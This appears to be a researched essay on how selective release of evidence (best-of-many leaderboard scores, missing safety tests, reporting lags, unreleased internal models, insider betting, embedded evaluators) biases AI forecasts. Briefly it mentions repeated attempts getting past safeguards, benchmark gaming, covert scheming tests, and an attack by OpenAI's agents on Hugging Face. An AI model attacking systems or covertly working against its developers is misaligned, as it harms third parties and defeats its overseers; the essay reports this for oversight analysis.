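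*Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) repeated the version without feedback with 60 new participants and got nearly the same result. Receivers guessed 2.25 on average for hidden numbers that averaged 1.79. Another 60 people played a game with two secret numbers, in which the sender could reveal both, one or neither. When senders revealed only one, the hidden number was no higher than the visible one in 87% of cases. Senders expected this to make receivers suspicious, but it didn't. Receivers guessed about 2.6 for the hidden number, which averaged 1.83. People may make the same mistake with a safety report that gives detailed results for biology and none for hacking.

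Feedback does not always teach people to be suspicious enough of silence. In an experiment with 414 students, reported in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), receivers judged whether an urn was red or yellow from balls that a sender chose to show them. The sender earned more if receivers leaned towards red, and players were told the truth after every round. The experiment was mainly about senders who pick the best of many results, but in two versions the sender could show every ball. In those versions, receivers who saw no balls still overestimated the chance of red by about 10 and 15 percentage points in the last 15 of 30 rounds. The balls were only an imperfect clue to the urn's colour, which may have made it harder to learn from mistakes.

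Two older experiments are more encouraging. They are the closest match to an embargo because they included senders who might have had nothing to show. Farina and Leccese report that the results were broadly in line with theory. But the receivers were buyers competing in auctions, so the results may not carry over to a legislator reading a report alone.

People also interpret silence in ways that suit them. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2025) found that participants were less sceptical of a silent sender when the sceptical conclusion threatened their view of themselves, and no more sceptical than usual when it flattered them. An official who approved a model may be slow to suspect that its developer is hiding a bad result, though the experiment did not test such a case.

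AI forecasters seldom get the quick feedback that helped Jin and colleagues' players, except on software flaws whose details come out within months.

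## Which biases does selective release create, and how can they be corrected?

Many developers practise selective release, publishing only part of the evidence after seeing all of it. Even if every number they publish is accurate, readers can get a wrong idea of the whole. To correct for this, a forecaster needs to know something about the denominator, the total number of tests, findings or models the developer chose from.

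Some of these biases make AI look more capable than it is and others make it look less capable, so a forecaster who discounts everything developers publish will fix some errors and make others worse.

| Bias | How it usually makes AI look | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the best of many results | More capable | Subtract the gain expected from luck, or test again |
| Showcase examples | More capable | Ask how many attempts failed |
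| Omitting unfavourable tests | Safer, or more capable | Use a fixed list of tests, and calculate bounds for missing results |
| Reporting delay | Less capable and less dangerous | Divide by the share of cases that should be public by now |
| Gap between released and internal models | Less capable and less dangerous | Add an estimate of the internal lead |
| Mistaking more effort for more ability | More capable | Compare models on equal budgets |

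### The best of many results

If ten equally good models take a noisy test, one will come top by luck. If their scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that all ten fall below a given level is the chance that one does, raised to the tenth power. The best of the ten will therefore score, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) above the mean. The average is 0.56 for the best of two and 2.25 for the best of 50, so most of the increase in the top score comes from the first few attempts.

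The best-known case of selective release in AI involves Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. Visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and Arena turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) drew on data from two million of these contests and found that a few companies had tested many private versions of a model and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4 in 2025, and Google tested 10 before releasing Gemma 3. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

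Singh and colleagues simulated the effect by drawing scores from a normal distribution with a mean of 1,200. The best of ten was about 100 points above the mean. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of the scores arbitrarily. This is a fair objection, because a 100-point gain from ten versions requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a standard deviation of 20 points would produce a gain of only 31. Arena itself estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

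Singh and colleagues also tried the method on the real leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the 17-point difference was ordinary noise. But a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise. The 38-point difference between the two versions of the larger model may partly reflect real quality, and choosing a version that really is better creates no bias if the company releases it.

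Fresh votes can separate luck from quality, because a lucky score tends to fall as new votes come in, while a real advantage lasts. Arena promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Its rules as of April 2026, published in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, extend this to any model a company tested anonymously before release, and Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. A company that wants a score listed before release must also confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. But companies may still test several private versions, and Arena shares those results only with them. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score, which would have shown outsiders how many versions each company had tested.

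A forecaster who knows how many versions a company tested can make a rough correction. Suppose the company tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the best score, 1,280. If noise gives the scores a standard deviation of 12 points, luck raises the best of ten by about 18 points on average (1.54 × 12), so a better estimate is 1,262. If the versions differ in quality, this correction is too large.

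Reporting the highest score can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) note in *Silent Updates* that some scores for dangerous abilities in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but it probably overstates what the released model will do.

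Attackers can also keep trying until one attempt succeeds. If a safeguard fails 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a small audit of the evidence available about a non-random set of AI models, found single-attempt attack results for 70% of the models but 100-attempt results for only 20%. A reader who sees only the single-attempt figure will probably overestimate how strong the safeguards are.

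### Showcase examples

A showcase example proves that a model did something at least once. For example, Help Net Security reports that Anthropic turned a known flaw in the Linux kernel into full control of a machine in under a day, for less than $2,000. To estimate how often this would work, a forecaster would also need to know how many other kernel flaws Anthropic had tried and failed to exploit, since one success in ten attempts suggests a much higher success rate than one in a thousand.

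Anthropic's Firefox experiment is more informative because the number of trials is known. According to Help Net Security, the 181 working exploits came from 250 trials, five for each of 50 known flaws, a success rate of 72%.

Not knowing the number of attempts matters more for some questions than for others. If a forecaster wants to know whether a model can ever do something dangerous, one genuine example is nearly conclusive. Even a low success rate may be enough to cause harm if attackers can try many times with little effort and easily tell when an attempt has worked. But one success tells a forecaster very little about whether companies can rely on the model for routine work.

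Even when a developer reports how many tests it ran, outsiders can't always repeat them. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal test software, very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. Simula added that this was common in the industry, and that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about some aspects of its tests. Such results may overstate what an ordinary customer can do with a model, but they are a better guide to the most the model can do.

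### Tests that go unreported

Developers report capability tests much more consistently than safety tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compared seven well-known models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Almost all developers gave results on the standard capability tests. On nine tests of qualities such as fairness, security and truthfulness, most entries were blank, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two. Stanford HAI cautions that the developers do run internal safety tests, but rarely report the results in a form outsiders can compare.

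The gap is wider in China. China Economic Review (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021. Only 31 had a published safety result that could be matched to the specific model, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have tested the others privately.

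Reports that do cover safety can leave out details that readers need to interpret them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports from three developers with a checklist for describing tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Weaknesses across the industry included the reporting of sample questions and of the conditions under which developers had tried to draw out the model's abilities. Without those conditions, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects a harmless model or a weak test that made the model look less dangerous than it is.

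Developers also have some freedom in how they run a test. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) points out that companies reporting the same benchmark may use different versions, tools or settings. A company that tries several settings and reports only the most flattering result is again choosing the best of many, although its report will seem to contain only one test.

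Omitting the harder version of a test has a similar effect. Stanford HAI describes a safety benchmark, AILuminate, on which several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse under deliberate attack. A developer that published only the ordinary-use rating would make its model look safer than it is, even though the rating was accurate.

The best remedy is for developers to adopt a fixed list of tests before anyone sees the results, and to explain any missing result, since a result is not always missing because it was bad. Until they do, forecasters can at least work out how much the missing results could matter.

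### Putting bounds on what nobody has checked

To bound the effect of missing results, a forecaster fills them in with the worst and then the best possible values. For example, by November 2, outside firms had judged 6,009 of Anthropic's 37,966 candidate software flaws to be real and had not reviewed 31,590.

- If none of the unreviewed candidates is real, the valid share is 6,009 out of 37,966, or 16%.
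- If all of them are real, it is 37,599 out of 37,966, or 99%.

The gap between the bounds equals the share of candidates that nobody has reviewed, here 83%. In May, when the firms had reviewed far fewer candidates, the bounds were 7% and 99%. More than 96% of the safety results for the Chinese models are missing, so we could learn almost nothing from the same method about how many would pass a test.

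Of the candidates that the firms reviewed, 94% were real. If that rate held for the rest, Anthropic would have about 35,800 real flaws. But the reviewed candidates may not be typical, because Anthropic prioritizes those of high and critical severity. This could bias the figure in either direction. Severe flaws may be easier to confirm, in which case 94% is too high for the rest. Or the model may produce more false alarms among the candidates it rates as serious, in which case 94% is too low. If the unreviewed candidates were half as likely to be real as the reviewed ones, the overall share would be 55%.

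Reviewing a small random sample would remove most of this uncertainty. Suppose the firms picked 200 of the unreviewed candidates at random and found that 150 were real. The estimated rate for the unreviewed group would be 75%, give or take about 6 percentage points, and the overall share would be between 73% and 83%. This would take about 3% as many reviews as the firms have already done. Anthropic has good reason to review the most severe flaws first, since that protects users sooner, but a sample this small would barely slow that work.

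### Results that have not come out yet

Delay makes AI look less capable and less dangerous, because recent findings are missing from the public count. If a forecaster knows what share of the findings should have appeared by now, she can correct for this:

*estimated total = cases now public ÷ share expected to be public*

Suppose 400 flaws are public, and 40% of all the flaws found should be public by now. The estimated total is 400 ÷ 0.40, or 1,000. The 40% has to come from experience. Forecasters usually take an older batch of findings that is now fully public and check what share of it had come out after the same length of time.

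This method underestimates the total when the backlog is growing. If maintainers are now slower than they were with the older batch, perhaps only 25% of the new findings have appeared, and the true total is 1,600. When shorter disclosure deadlines take effect in 2027, findings will come out sooner, and a forecaster who still uses the old share will likely overestimate the total.

Anthropic's figures show how large the error can be. According to Help Net Security, maintainers had acknowledged 91% of the flaws reported to them by May 22. By November 2 the share had fallen to 71%. A forecaster who saw only the 3,635 acknowledgements in November and assumed the May rate still held would have estimated about 4,000 reports, when the true number was 27% higher.

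Dividing the number of public flaws by the share that is usually public can give the wrong total if the rate of discovery changes, even when the publication delay stays the same. Suppose every flaw becomes public three months after someone finds it. If researchers find 100 flaws a month for five months, those from the first two months are public, which is 200 of the 500, or 40%. If they instead find 20 in the first month and double the number every month, only 60 of the 620 are public, or about 10%. A forecaster who divided 60 by 40% would estimate 150 flaws, less than a quarter of the true total. It is safer to correct each month's findings separately, according to their age. The forecaster still has to extrapolate for the latest months, where nothing is public yet.

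Independent tests are also late. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) notes that most scores for the newest models come from their developers, and that independent checks follow weeks or months after release. Academic research lags too, so a paper that finds AI bad at some task may be correct about a model that is no longer among the best. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examines how academic papers misjudge where the frontier is, and proposes that they report exactly which version of a model they tested and how.

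### Models that outsiders cannot test

The public record also leaves out models that companies use only internally. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic gave itself 24 hours to test the alignment of Mythos Preview before wide internal use, and that staff then used the model widely during the later stages of its development. The lag between internal use and release is indefinite for a model that Anthropic doesn't plan to release, such as Model 2.

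Nobody outside the companies can measure the usual lag. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators can't independently find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how companies use them. The paper calls the problem circular, because regulators need this information to oversee the systems, but only oversight could force companies to provide it.

Comparisons based on public models are likely to be biased. *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* found that open models, which anyone can download, were an average of 8 points behind closed ones on Epoch AI's capability index (90% interval: 7 to 11). Epoch AI warned that the true gap was probably larger, because the leading closed developers don't always release their best models.

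A forecaster can use these numbers to make a crude correction. A gap of 8 points over four months is about 2 points a month. If she thinks the best internal model is three months ahead of the best public one, she should add 6 points to the public model's score. The length of the lead is a guess, though, and if she thinks it could be anything from one to six months, she should add between 2 and 12 points.

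The lead of internal models over public ones may also grow. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected a public release. One suggested that companies would train a large model, keep it, and use it to make the cheaper models they sell. Others thought that the need for revenue, leaks by staff and a culture of boasting would push companies towards openness. If companies do keep these models internal, a correction based on past leads will be too small.

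Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report benchmark scores for internal models after every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first, which would keep outsiders no more than about three months behind. They admit that such reports would be hard to verify without access to the models.

Even for released models, outsiders may not know which version a test result describes. Some testers of Mythos Preview had an early version that was much weaker than the one Anthropic's partners used. Abraham and Bucknall found that seven of nine AI companies publish numerical safety results, but none lets outsiders verify that the model they are using is the one the company tested. DeepSeek, for instance, kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while changing the underlying model in ten documented releases. This bias can go either way, because an update can make a model safer or more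 dangerous. Companies could correct it by giving each version a digital fingerprint that users can check, as Replicate already does for the models it hosts for other developers.

### More effort or more ability?

The number of flaws found, or a test score, may rise because people tried harder. In June 2026, 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 high- and critical-severity flaws, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before Mythos Preview came out. Part of the rise came from the extra searching that Anthropic's credits paid for.

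The number of flaws found equals the number of searches multiplied by the average number of flaws found per search. If these organisations searched twice as much as in the earlier record month, a 3.5-fold rise means they found 75% more flaws per search. If they searched three times as much, they found only about 17% more per search. We can't tell from Epoch AI's count which of these happened, because nobody has published how much the organisations searched.

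Dividing the number of flaws found by search effort can overcorrect. People find the easiest flaws first, so a better model that searches well-examined code may find no more per hour than its predecessor. The bias in the raw count reverses when effort falls. If the credits run out and companies search less, the number of new flaws will drop even though the models are as capable as before.

Developers can also focus their effort on one particular test. Singh and colleagues trained several copies of a model on the same amount of data, but varied how much of it came from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by an AI model, so the result is weak evidence about the live leaderboard. But Singh and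 colleagues also found that 7.3% of the live leaderboard's questions from December 2024 came up again, word for word, in January. A company with access to last month's questions would therefore have some advantage, though probably much less than in the experiment.

Several biases can affect the same figure. Epoch AI's count for June understates how many flaws AI had found by then, because many were still under embargo, and overstates how much the models had improved, because companies were also searching more. Forecasters shouldn't assume these errors cancel out. The delay correction estimates how many flaws have been found but not yet disclosed, but only a comparison on equal budgets can show how much of the rise is due to better models.

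## Do people with secret information forecast better?

People who work inside an AI company need fewer of these corrections, because they can see the failed tests and unreleased models that outsiders have to estimate. That should make them better forecasters if they use the information well. The best-known attempt to measure how much access helps comes from US intelligence.

### The analysts and the volunteers

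IARPA, an agency that funds research for US intelligence, ran a four-year forecasting tournament in the early 2010s. One team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and each year named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". During the third year, intelligence analysts with classified access bet points instead of money on many of the same questions in an internal prediction market. Over 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, the project's best method had an average error 34.7% lower than the analysts' market (0.15 instead of 0.23, on a version of the Brier score), according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts.

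The winning method was a formula for pooling survey forecasts. It took each volunteer's latest forecast, gave more weight to people with a good record, relevant expertise and certain psychological traits, and then moved the pooled forecast towards 0% or 100%. This last step is meant to recover some of the crowd's information that averaging loses. Suppose two people start at 50%, see separate pieces of evidence and each move to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Their average is 70%, but someone who had seen both pieces would multiply the odds and reach 49 to 9, or 84%.

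IARPA's researchers picked this method after seeing the results, so it may have benefited from luck. But they said several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it, which suggests that choosing it afterward explains very little of the gap.

The result usually described as superforecasters beating intelligence analysts by 30% came from comparing a pool of forecasters with a market price, not with the average analyst. Oliver, commenting on a review of this research, pointed out that the pool contained thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts. Fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed by then, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler don't know what he had seen. AI Impacts'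 *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a similar claim of "25 or 30 percent", and a 2017 paper by members of the project credited superforecasters with the win.

Good Judgment argues indirectly that superforecasters would have won anyway. In the tournament's fourth year, superforecasters had their own market, and the company found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between that market and the pooled survey. This makes the claim plausible, but the argument combines two comparisons from different years, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the market and the survey were equally accurate.

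*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), the review Oliver was commenting on, gives a better clue about the value of secret information. It reports that the project also ran a prediction market for volunteers, which did about as well as the analysts' market. Access to classified information made no visible difference when both groups used roughly the same method. The simple average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market, so the pooling formula accounts for much of the famous result.

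Secret information may still have helped the analysts while something else held them back. Their market had thousands of participants but apparently little trading, and prices in such a market are slow to reflect what participants know. A commenter on the review added that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble, so it is unclear how often the analysts were forecasting in their own field. The tournament also needed questions that could be settled in public, and secret information is probably most useful on questions that outsiders would not know to ask.

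### What happens when analysts read the secret report

*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) came closer to isolating the effect of access, although that was not its main purpose. Stastny and Lehner took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports that only a limited group could read. The reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence" instead of numbers, so five experienced analysts estimated the probability that each report implied. Stastny and Lehner then compared these estimates with prices on the analysts' market. The market prices were off by an average of 30 percentage points, and the estimates from the reports by 42.

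Both sides had classified access, so the comparison is between two ways of using secret information. The people who wrote the reports were among the government's leading experts on their topics, yet when readers interpreted a report as giving an event a 60% to 80% chance, the event happened only a third of the time. This was partly because the reports were vaguely worded. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the readers' estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more.

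Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, objected that the estimates reflected the five readers' own views as much as the reports. The readers had made their own forecasts before opening each report, and these correlated with the estimates they later drew from it. The two researchers replied that any two forecasts of the same events will correlate, just as anyone's guesses about monthly temperatures in Toronto will correlate with a weather website's figures. They roughly estimated that bias from the readers' own views accounted for only about 12% of the variation in their estimates.

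Mandel's reanalysis also gives Brier scores for the readers' own forecasts:

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Analysts' market | 0.188 |
| Readers, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Readers, after reading it | 0.150 |
| What readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |

The second and third rows compare the same people's forecasts before and after they read a restricted document. Their average error fell by about 23%. But Stastny and Lehner counted 113 forecasts that improved and 91 that got worse, a difference that could be due to chance. The readers were analysts with security clearances who already knew a good deal, so an outsider might have gained more.

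The readers seem to have learned more from the reports' reasoning than from their conclusions. In 37 cases they moved their own forecasts away from the one they found in the report, and in 32 of those they became more accurate. AI companies often publish a conclusion, such as a "low" risk rating, and redact the reasoning. If these 37 cases are typical, the redacted reasoning would be more useful to the public than the published conclusion.

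### Does a "secret" label make evidence look better?

Access can also do harm if people trust information merely because it is secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) tested whether they do in three experiments on US foreign policy. In the first, people gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates.

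The second experiment used two real government papers from 1995 about whether the United States should stop Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. The State Department favoured intervening and the National Security Council opposed it (Roggeveen 2013, *Want your report to be read and believed?*). The researchers told some participants that one paper had been classified, and told others that the second paper had been. On a scale from 1 to 11, participants rated the quality of the information at 7.46 on average when they thought it had been secret and 6.93 when they thought it had been public (Richey 2013, *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*).

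*Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier, 2013) quotes the researchers' account of the third experiment, which used a single 1978 memo about selling jets to Taiwan. People who thought the memo had been secret found it more useful, important and accurate, and judged the National Security Council's decisions to be wiser. This may be the most worrying of the three results for AI policy, because an official who says they have seen confidential tests could win approval for a decision without anyone learning whether the tests support it.

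The effect in the second experiment was fairly small, about half a point on an 11-point scale. It is also debatable whether participants were wrong to give weight to the secrecy label. In a comment on Richey's article, Dick Heuer asked for evidence that a classified report is no more likely to be accurate than a newspaper story on the same event. Several of Schneier's readers made related points, including that officials may write more frankly in private and can draw on more sources. The participants couldn't check the facts in a paper about Belarusian jets, so the label was reasonable evidence for them. Relying on it becomes a bias if readers who can judge the contents still rate a document higher because it is classified, or if officials classify so much that the label is no longer informative.

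Attempts to find the effect elsewhere have had mixed results. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) mentions two such attempts. Pedersen and Jansen found that analysts gave secret information more weight, but not on simpler problems. Mandel and colleagues found no effect when participants received only descriptions of the information. Insiders may not all overvalue secret information, but it is worth asking them which public facts would have led to the same forecast.

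### The record on AI

In AI, people close to the technology have recently forecast better than generalists. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders expected slightly too much. Superforecasters, for instance, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

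An older set of forecasts supports the same conclusion. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI specialists how likely it was that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave it 2.3% and the specialists 8.6%. An AI reached that level in July 2025, so their Brier scores were about 0.95 and 0.84. Both are very poor, since a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, but the specialists were closer.

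Access to secret information may help explain why AI company leaders come first in Todd's ranking. They see a new model's results months before the public and know how much computing power they have ordered. But many AI specialists have no such access and still did better than superforecasters, so expertise probably matters too. In 2022, technicalities and colleagues suspected that expertise might help more in forecasting machine learning than in forecasting geopolitics, though they gave this only a 40% chance of being true.

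Company leaders also have some control over the outcome. Unlike a superforecaster, a chief executive who predicts a release or a revenue figure can hire people, buy chips and change prices to make the prediction come true.

The hardest explanation to rule out is that leaders are habitually optimistic and the period happened to suit them. Suppose well-informed leaders would have predicted fast progress 95% of the time before a period like this one, and habitually optimistic leaders 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio in favour of "informed" is then 95/90, about 1.06, so the leaders' success is almost no evidence that they knew anything. Scoring more questions helps less than it seems to, because a single surprise in the pace of progress can decide most of them. Cases where leaders predicted that something would be slow, outsiders disagreed, and the leaders were right would be much more informative.

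Todd expected faster AI progress than most, but still predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September.

Staff at AI companies seldom publish forecasts precise enough to score. In one of the clearer ones, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That was too early for the software industry as a whole. In October Amodei said it had come true within Anthropic and some of the companies it works with. Outsiders could not check this, but it may be true. People at AI companies see what is possible in their own offices and may misjudge how long everyone else will take to adopt it, so their access should help more in forecasting what a model can do than in forecasting its effect on the economy.

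A fairer test would ask laboratory staff and outside specialists the same questions about what will happen by specific dates, then score everyone in both groups, including the staff who turned out to be wrong. Without such a test, Todd's ranking is a good reason to distrust superforecasters' low numbers on AI, but a weaker reason to adopt company leaders' high ones.

### Betting on what the company hasn't announced

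Insiders' knowledge can also reach the public through prediction markets. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 10 cents corresponds to a probability of roughly 10%. An employee who knows that a model will come out on Thursday can buy at 10 cents and collect $1, and these purchases push up the price, which everyone can see.

People have probably used secret information to bet on AI companies several times. In late 2025 an anonymous account on the prediction market Polymarket made about $1 million by predicting Google's list of the year's top searches, and it had earlier profited from a bet on the release of a Gemini model. In February 2026 WIRED reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. It also reported that an analysis by the trading-data company Unusual Whales found 13 new accounts that had bet more than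 $300,000 on the right outcome in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. New accounts and good timing are suspicious, but they don't prove the traders had inside knowledge. The firing is better evidence, because OpenAI could compare the employee's bets with what that person knew.

Contracts on AI model rankings are especially exposed to insider trading. Polymarket has used Arena's leaderboard to settle bets on which company has the best model. Staff at a company testing an unreleased version on Arena could know which company was about to take first place before any outside trader did.

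The same problem exists outside AI. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes bets that exposed military plans. ABC 10 News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (2026) reports that in October Kalshi, a rival market, was examining a handful of small bets that had correctly picked a long shot as the next White House press secretary. Small bets may earn their owner a profit without moving the price enough for anyone else to learn much.

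Companies and markets have responded with bans. OpenAI forbids staff to use its confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets. *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading* (Hong, 2026) reports that Kalshi is trying to show that it polices insider trading. Lawyers have also started to advise traders, and *Insider Trading Meets Prediction Markets* (Payne, Morris and Raja, 2026) sets out six steps for traders to take.

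Some economists, notably Robin Hanson, have argued that insider trading is useful because it makes prices more accurate. This helps forecasters in the short run. But insiders win their money from people who know less, and if those people leave, the insiders have nobody to trade with and the price stops moving. Markets also give employees a financial reason to break the confidentiality agreements that make companies willing to share information with outside testers.

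How much a forecaster should change her estimate after a sudden price rise depends on how well bans on insider trading work. Suppose she thinks a model has a 10% chance of being released this week, and the price of a contract on its release jumps with no public news. If insiders trade freely, she might expect such a jump before 20% of releases and in 5% of other weeks. The likelihood ratio is then 4, and she should raise her estimate to about 31%. If bans deter most insiders, she might expect a jump before only 8% of releases and still in 5% of other weeks. The ratio is then 1.6, and she should raise her estimate to about 15%. In both cases, a week without a jump should lower her estimate only slightly, to no less than about 9%.

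A prediction market needs an outcome that it can settle in public, such as a release date or a leaderboard position. These outcomes don't directly show whether the model is dangerous. An employee who has seen an alarming test result can't bet on it if the company will never publish it.

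## Whom can outsiders rely on to read the evidence for them?

A company may never publish an alarming test result, but it may show the result to a trusted intermediary, an outside body that reads confidential evidence and reports its conclusions to people who aren't allowed to see it. The report is still testimony, because the public can't see the evidence. But the intermediary may notice mistakes that the developer missed or preferred not to mention.

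In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace. Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR had read. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was not false, but only someone who had read both versions could have pointed out the difference.

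How far a forecaster should trust an intermediary's endorsement depends on how often the intermediary would endorse a false claim. Suppose she thinks a developer's claim that a model is safe is 70% likely to be true, and the intermediary always endorses such claims when they are true. If the intermediary has enough access to catch 80% of false claims, it will endorse the other 20%. The likelihood ratio is then 5, and an endorsement should raise her probability to 92%. If it has shallower access and catches only 40%, the ratio is about 1.7 and an endorsement should raise her probability only to 80%.

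A developer's right to edit the report can cancel the benefit of deeper access. Suppose the intermediary has the 80% chance of noticing a false claim, but half the time the developer gets the criticism removed, leaving a favourable report. Then 60% of false claims receive a favourable report, and the forecaster's confidence in the claim should again stop at 80%. If the developer can only block the whole report, a favourable report still has a likelihood ratio of 5, but blocking a critical one leaves the public without a warning when it most needs one.

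### What the agreements allow

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested nearly finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, thinks this is too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind this year's attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss risks that depend on how a company uses and monitors a model internally.

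After that attack, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has given six METR staff company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses what happens inside AI models) as "embedded assessors".

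OpenAI's version of embedded assessment is narrower than promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

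It also matters who chooses the questions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's first assessment at OpenAI will cover the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run but can't choose a different one. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so outsiders will at least know where to be suspicious.

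Assessors' right to publish has changed most. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with assessors at the time, which required them to submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. One excerpt makes both the assessor's own work and the terms of the agreement confidential, so an assessor could have needed permission to disclose the restrictions it was under. Another lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

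Some newer agreements give evaluators more freedom. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve it. But when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish.

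OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so. Transluce will test at least one of the models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders know least about, but it may not publish those results.

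Developers may also want time to act before the public hears of a problem. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, describes principles under which a developer could fix what an assessor finds before publication, much as a software maker can fix a flaw during an embargo.

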